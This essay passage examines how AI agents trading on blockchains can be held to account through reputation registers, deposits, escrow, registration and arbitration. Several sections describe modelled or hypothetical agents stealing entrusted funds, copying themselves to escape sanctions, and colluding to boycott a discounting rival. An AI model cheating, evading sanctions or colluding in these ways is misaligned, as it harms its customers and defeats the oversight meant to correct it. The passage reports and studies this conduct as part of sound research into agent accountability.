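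Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the identity and reputation registers on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 registrations they counted did not correspond to working agents. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents in all. They found no working validation register on any of the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves that register out for a similar reason.

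The reputation registers held about 155,000 entries, and over 98 per cent contained no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. On Base, 94 per cent of reviewers had never sent a payment of the kind that agents there usually accept. An owner cannot rate his own agent directly, but he can open another account and use it to rate the agent.

The numbers also lack a common scale. Some reviewers enter a rating out of 5, others a rating out of 100, and others an agent's revenue in dollars. The standard's summary takes a plain average, so one extreme entry can ruin a good record. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single entry of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if the register accepted only numbers from 0 to 100, one perfect rating would lift the typical rated agent above 90. An entry costs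 about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

Xiong and colleagues also traced the money that first funded each reviewer's account. On Base, 91 per cent of reviewers belonged to groups with a common source of funds. When they removed those groups' feedback, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no rating left, compared with 16 per cent on Ethereum. A common source does not prove collusion, since a company might fund accounts for many genuine users, but the groups often gave similar scores to one agent after another.

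The designers expected other services to filter out unreliable reviewers and did not intend the plain average to measure trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that no system for rating reviewers existed yet. There was also little money to protect. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents. The findings therefore show what happens when anyone can add to a record almost for free, and a market with more at stake might guard its record better.

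Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment. This would help, but an owner could pay his own agent from a second account and get most of the money back. They also want to limit the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds, and to make influence cost more when more money depends on the score.

A blockchain at least stops an owner from deleting a bad entry from the agent's record. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which traders can manipulate their records, and cooperation always breaks down if the traders are long-lived. But if the record is permanent, an agent may be punished forever for an accident. Owners can also sell an ERC-8004 identity, so a cheat could buy a good reputation that somebody else earned.

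### Who bears the sanction

Even an accurate record deters cheating only if a bad reputation affects someone who can change the agent's behaviour. A butcher who cheats takes the money, gets the bad reputation and decides what to do next. When an AI agent cheats, its user may keep the money, while the bad reputation falls on one running copy of a model that another company trained.

Excluding only the copy that cheated is the mildest punishment and the easiest to escape. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, say that AI agents lack "identity friction". A person cannot easily change their body or relationships, but a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which people set up to carry on a failed firm's business without its debts.

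An owner may also replace an agent for reasons unrelated to cheating. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and in each period there is a one-in-five chance that the owner will switch to a new agent that does not inherit the old one's reputation. The effective discount factor for future trade under the old name is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below the 0.75 that a trader needed to stay honest in the earlier example. If the new agent keeps the old name, the owner has as much reason as before to protect it, but buyers have to judge whether one model's record predicts how its successor will behave.

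A market could instead exclude every copy of the model. This is harsher, but it is a sensible precaution because copies run the same software, so what one does is evidence of what the others would do in the same situation. A buyer who hears that one copy cheated therefore has a selfish reason to avoid the rest. Hadfield and Koh similarly point out that when many firms use copies of the same agent, their errors tend to coincide instead of cancelling out.

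The evidence is weaker when copies have different instructions, because instructions strongly affected how often Erlei and Meub's AI sellers cheated. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent may also combine a model from one company with further training from another and data from a third. A useful record would have to show the agent's model version and its user's instructions, but a user who had told it to cheat would want to hide those instructions.

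A boycott of all copies would also put pressure on the developer, much as London's court put pressure on Florence by seizing the goods of Florentines who owed nothing. A developer at risk of losing customers would have a reason to compensate the victim, correct the model or cut off the user responsible. Leibo and colleagues don't make the comparison with medieval towns, but they discuss a scheme with a similar logic, in which new agents would inherit their creators' reputation and an organisation's reputation could suffer when one of its agents caused harm.

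The parallel has limits. Florence's court could seize a debtor's goods, but a developer may know little about a customer beyond his payment details, and has no control over someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer. Traders might also find the boycott too costly. If half of all sellers used the same model, a buyer who refused to deal with them would lose half her suppliers. Rival developers would have a reason to trick one copy into cheating, since that could trigger a boycott of every copy.

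### How trust raises the reward for betrayal

If the person behind an agent can't be punished, the agent's honesty depends on how much its reputation is worth to that person. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model an agent whose reputation consists of its average rating and the length of the record behind that rating, both of which attract business. In each period, the agent can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name.

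In the earlier examples, the gain from cheating didn't depend on how much trade a person had to lose, so a more profitable business made him more reliable. In this model, the gain grows with the business. Suppose customers entrust an agent with 100 per period and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can earn a fee of 6 per cent or steal 70 per cent, the rates that Gatta and colleagues use in most of their simulations. If its business stays the same size, its honest fees are worth 60 today, including this period's, while theft brings in 70. Suppose also that starting again under a new name costs it 20, net of what it will earn under that name. Stealing would then leave it 10 worse off, so it stays honest.

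If a better reputation brings the agent ten times as much business, its fees are worth 600 and it can steal 700, so it gains 80 by stealing and paying 20 to start again. The agent has a reason to cheat once it handles more than 200 per period. This limit rises in proportion to the cost of starting again, so it would be 50 if that cost were 5 and 2,000 if it were 200.

A higher fee can reverse the effect. At 8 per cent, honest fees are worth 80 for every 70 the agent could steal, and more business makes betrayal less attractive. In general, when reputation changes slowly and the agent makes no deposit, a better reputation increases the temptation if

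share it can steal > fee rate/(1 − discount factor).

In the simulations, when a few deals can change a reputation substantially, temptation can rise over some ranges and fall over others.

Customers in the model respond to an agent's record without considering that a busier agent may have more reason to cheat. Real customers could protect themselves by limiting how much they entrust to an agent. *AgentValve* points out that ERC-8004 sets no such limit, so a buyer's agent that acts on a score alone could risk any amount. Individual limits may not be enough, because 500 customers who each risk 2 still give the agent 1,000 to steal.

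An agent can sometimes cheat and keep trading under the same name. Suppose the latest deal counts for a tenth of an agent's rating. One betrayal then lowers a perfect rating of 1 only to 0.9, and under the demand formula in the simulations, an agent with a long record loses only about 5 per cent of its business. Gatta and colleagues find that betrayal is generally less attractive when the agent has to start over afterwards. To deter theft, a market should therefore not let hundreds of good ratings outweigh a single theft.

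### Deposits and escrow

A deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats can deter theft even when nobody can find the agent or its owner afterwards. Suppose the agent in the example has to deposit 20 for every 100 it handles. Stealing 70 would then leave it with 50, which is less than the 60 its honest fees are worth. More business no longer gives it a reason to cheat, because both amounts grow in proportion.

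The deposit also costs honest agents money, because they cannot use it while it is held. If it could earn 3 per cent per period elsewhere, an honest agent loses 0.6 per period, or 6 in present value. Honest work is then worth 54, still more than the 50 from theft. If it could earn 10 per cent, an honest agent would lose 20 in present value, as much as a thief loses, and the temptation to steal would be as strong as it was without the deposit.

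Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on deposits to reduce this cost. They also find that honest agents supply lower quality when they must deposit more. The deposit makes each customer less profitable, so a good rating is worth less effort. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents betrayal. Like an entry fee, a deposit may also keep out honest newcomers who have little money.

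Somebody still has to decide when an agent has cheated. ERC-8183, a draft standard proposed in February 2026, leaves a similar decision to an evaluator. The client pays for a job in advance, and a program holds the money in escrow. Once the provider submits the work, the program pays the provider if the evaluator approves it and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it. If the evaluator does nothing, the client can get the money back after a deadline.

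As on AlphaBay, both sides then depend on a third party. In *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider could bribe the evaluator, or that one person could secretly control both. An attacker could also create many fake evaluators to increase the chance that one of them decides.

A program can do the evaluator's job when the right answer is exact. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tested the escrow with tasks in which the provider had to compute a document's digital fingerprint, a number that anyone can recalculate. In two versions, a program recalculated the fingerprint before accepting or rejecting the work. The tests used a local copy of the blockchain and test money. There seem to be no published figures on how many real jobs use ERC-8183.

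### Registration, arbitration and rules in code

A deposit covers only part of what an agent could steal or damage, so other proposals focus on the people behind the agents. Hadfield and Koh consider a rule that every agent entering into a contract must have a registered person or company legally responsible for its actions. This would supply much of the persistent identity and exit cost that AI agents lack, because owners can replace their software much more easily than they can change their own legal identity.

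They also see legal obstacles. The law seldom holds people liable for conduct they could neither foresee nor control, and a person is usually liable for an agent's acts only when they fall within the authority he gave it or appeared to give it. Someone who tells an AI agent to make a million dollars has said little about which methods he authorises. Leibo and colleagues worry that registration might lead poor people to sell their identity credentials to AI systems, which could use them to evade sanctions.

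Hadfield and Koh's other option is to treat an agent like a company, which can sue and be sued and has assets that a court can seize. Leibo and colleagues think this may be necessary when nobody can find an owner, for example because the owner has died and the agent earns enough to pay for its own computing. They compare this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it if its owners do not appear.

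An owner could evade this by leaving his agent almost no money. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. They take the idea from Roman law, under which slave owners could give a slave a separate fund to trade with and were liable only up to the value of that fund. Registered capital has the same drawback as a deposit, because honest agents have to lock up money too.

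Leibo and colleagues also describe a modern form of outlawry, the medieval punishment that removed a person from the law's protection. The companies that provide the underlying models would check a list of sanctioned agents before serving anyone, and other agents would refuse to deal with those on the list or risk sanctions themselves. This would create a closed group and a motive to punish. It would give a few companies great power over who could trade, and they might use it against competitors, as New York's diamond dealers did when they expelled Rapaport.

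In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) propose extending arbitration to deals between AI agents. Each deal would include a record of a responsible person, the organisation he acts for, the terms, the governing law and the limits of the agent's authority. Arbitration bodies could then apply their existing procedures when something went wrong. Fisher and McCormack consider reputation useful but insufficient, because knowing how an agent has behaved doesn't reveal who is behind it. McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association and Fisher heads the company Integra Ledger, and both organisations could gain from such a system.

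The proposal relies on the shadow of the law, since Fisher and McCormack want agreements that a court or arbitrator can enforce against someone. Without such preparations, McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman expect costly and unpredictable rulings. They think courts will apply legal doctrines that nobody designed for AI agents, according to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* Even a well-prepared case may not be worth bringing, because a human arbitrator would cost far more than the 70 cents that the median agent on Base had received. Fisher and McCormack accept that a two-dollar purchase needs fewer safeguards than a five-million-euro contract.

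Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose in *AgentCity* that agents write their own rules by debate and vote, then publish them as smart contracts that software carries out. People could read these rules even though they cannot follow the agents' reasoning. Humans would judge misconduct, and the penalties would fall on each agent's owner. Ruan and Zhang argue that owners would then keep their agents in line, and that the whole group would behave well as long as most owners were reasonable. But penalizing owners requires knowing who they are, so the system would also need registration. An owner may also let his agent cheat other people if he expects the profit to exceed the penalty.

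Agents that can discipline one another could also do so in ways that harm their users. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. A group of selling agents might similarly boycott an agent that offered its customers a discount.
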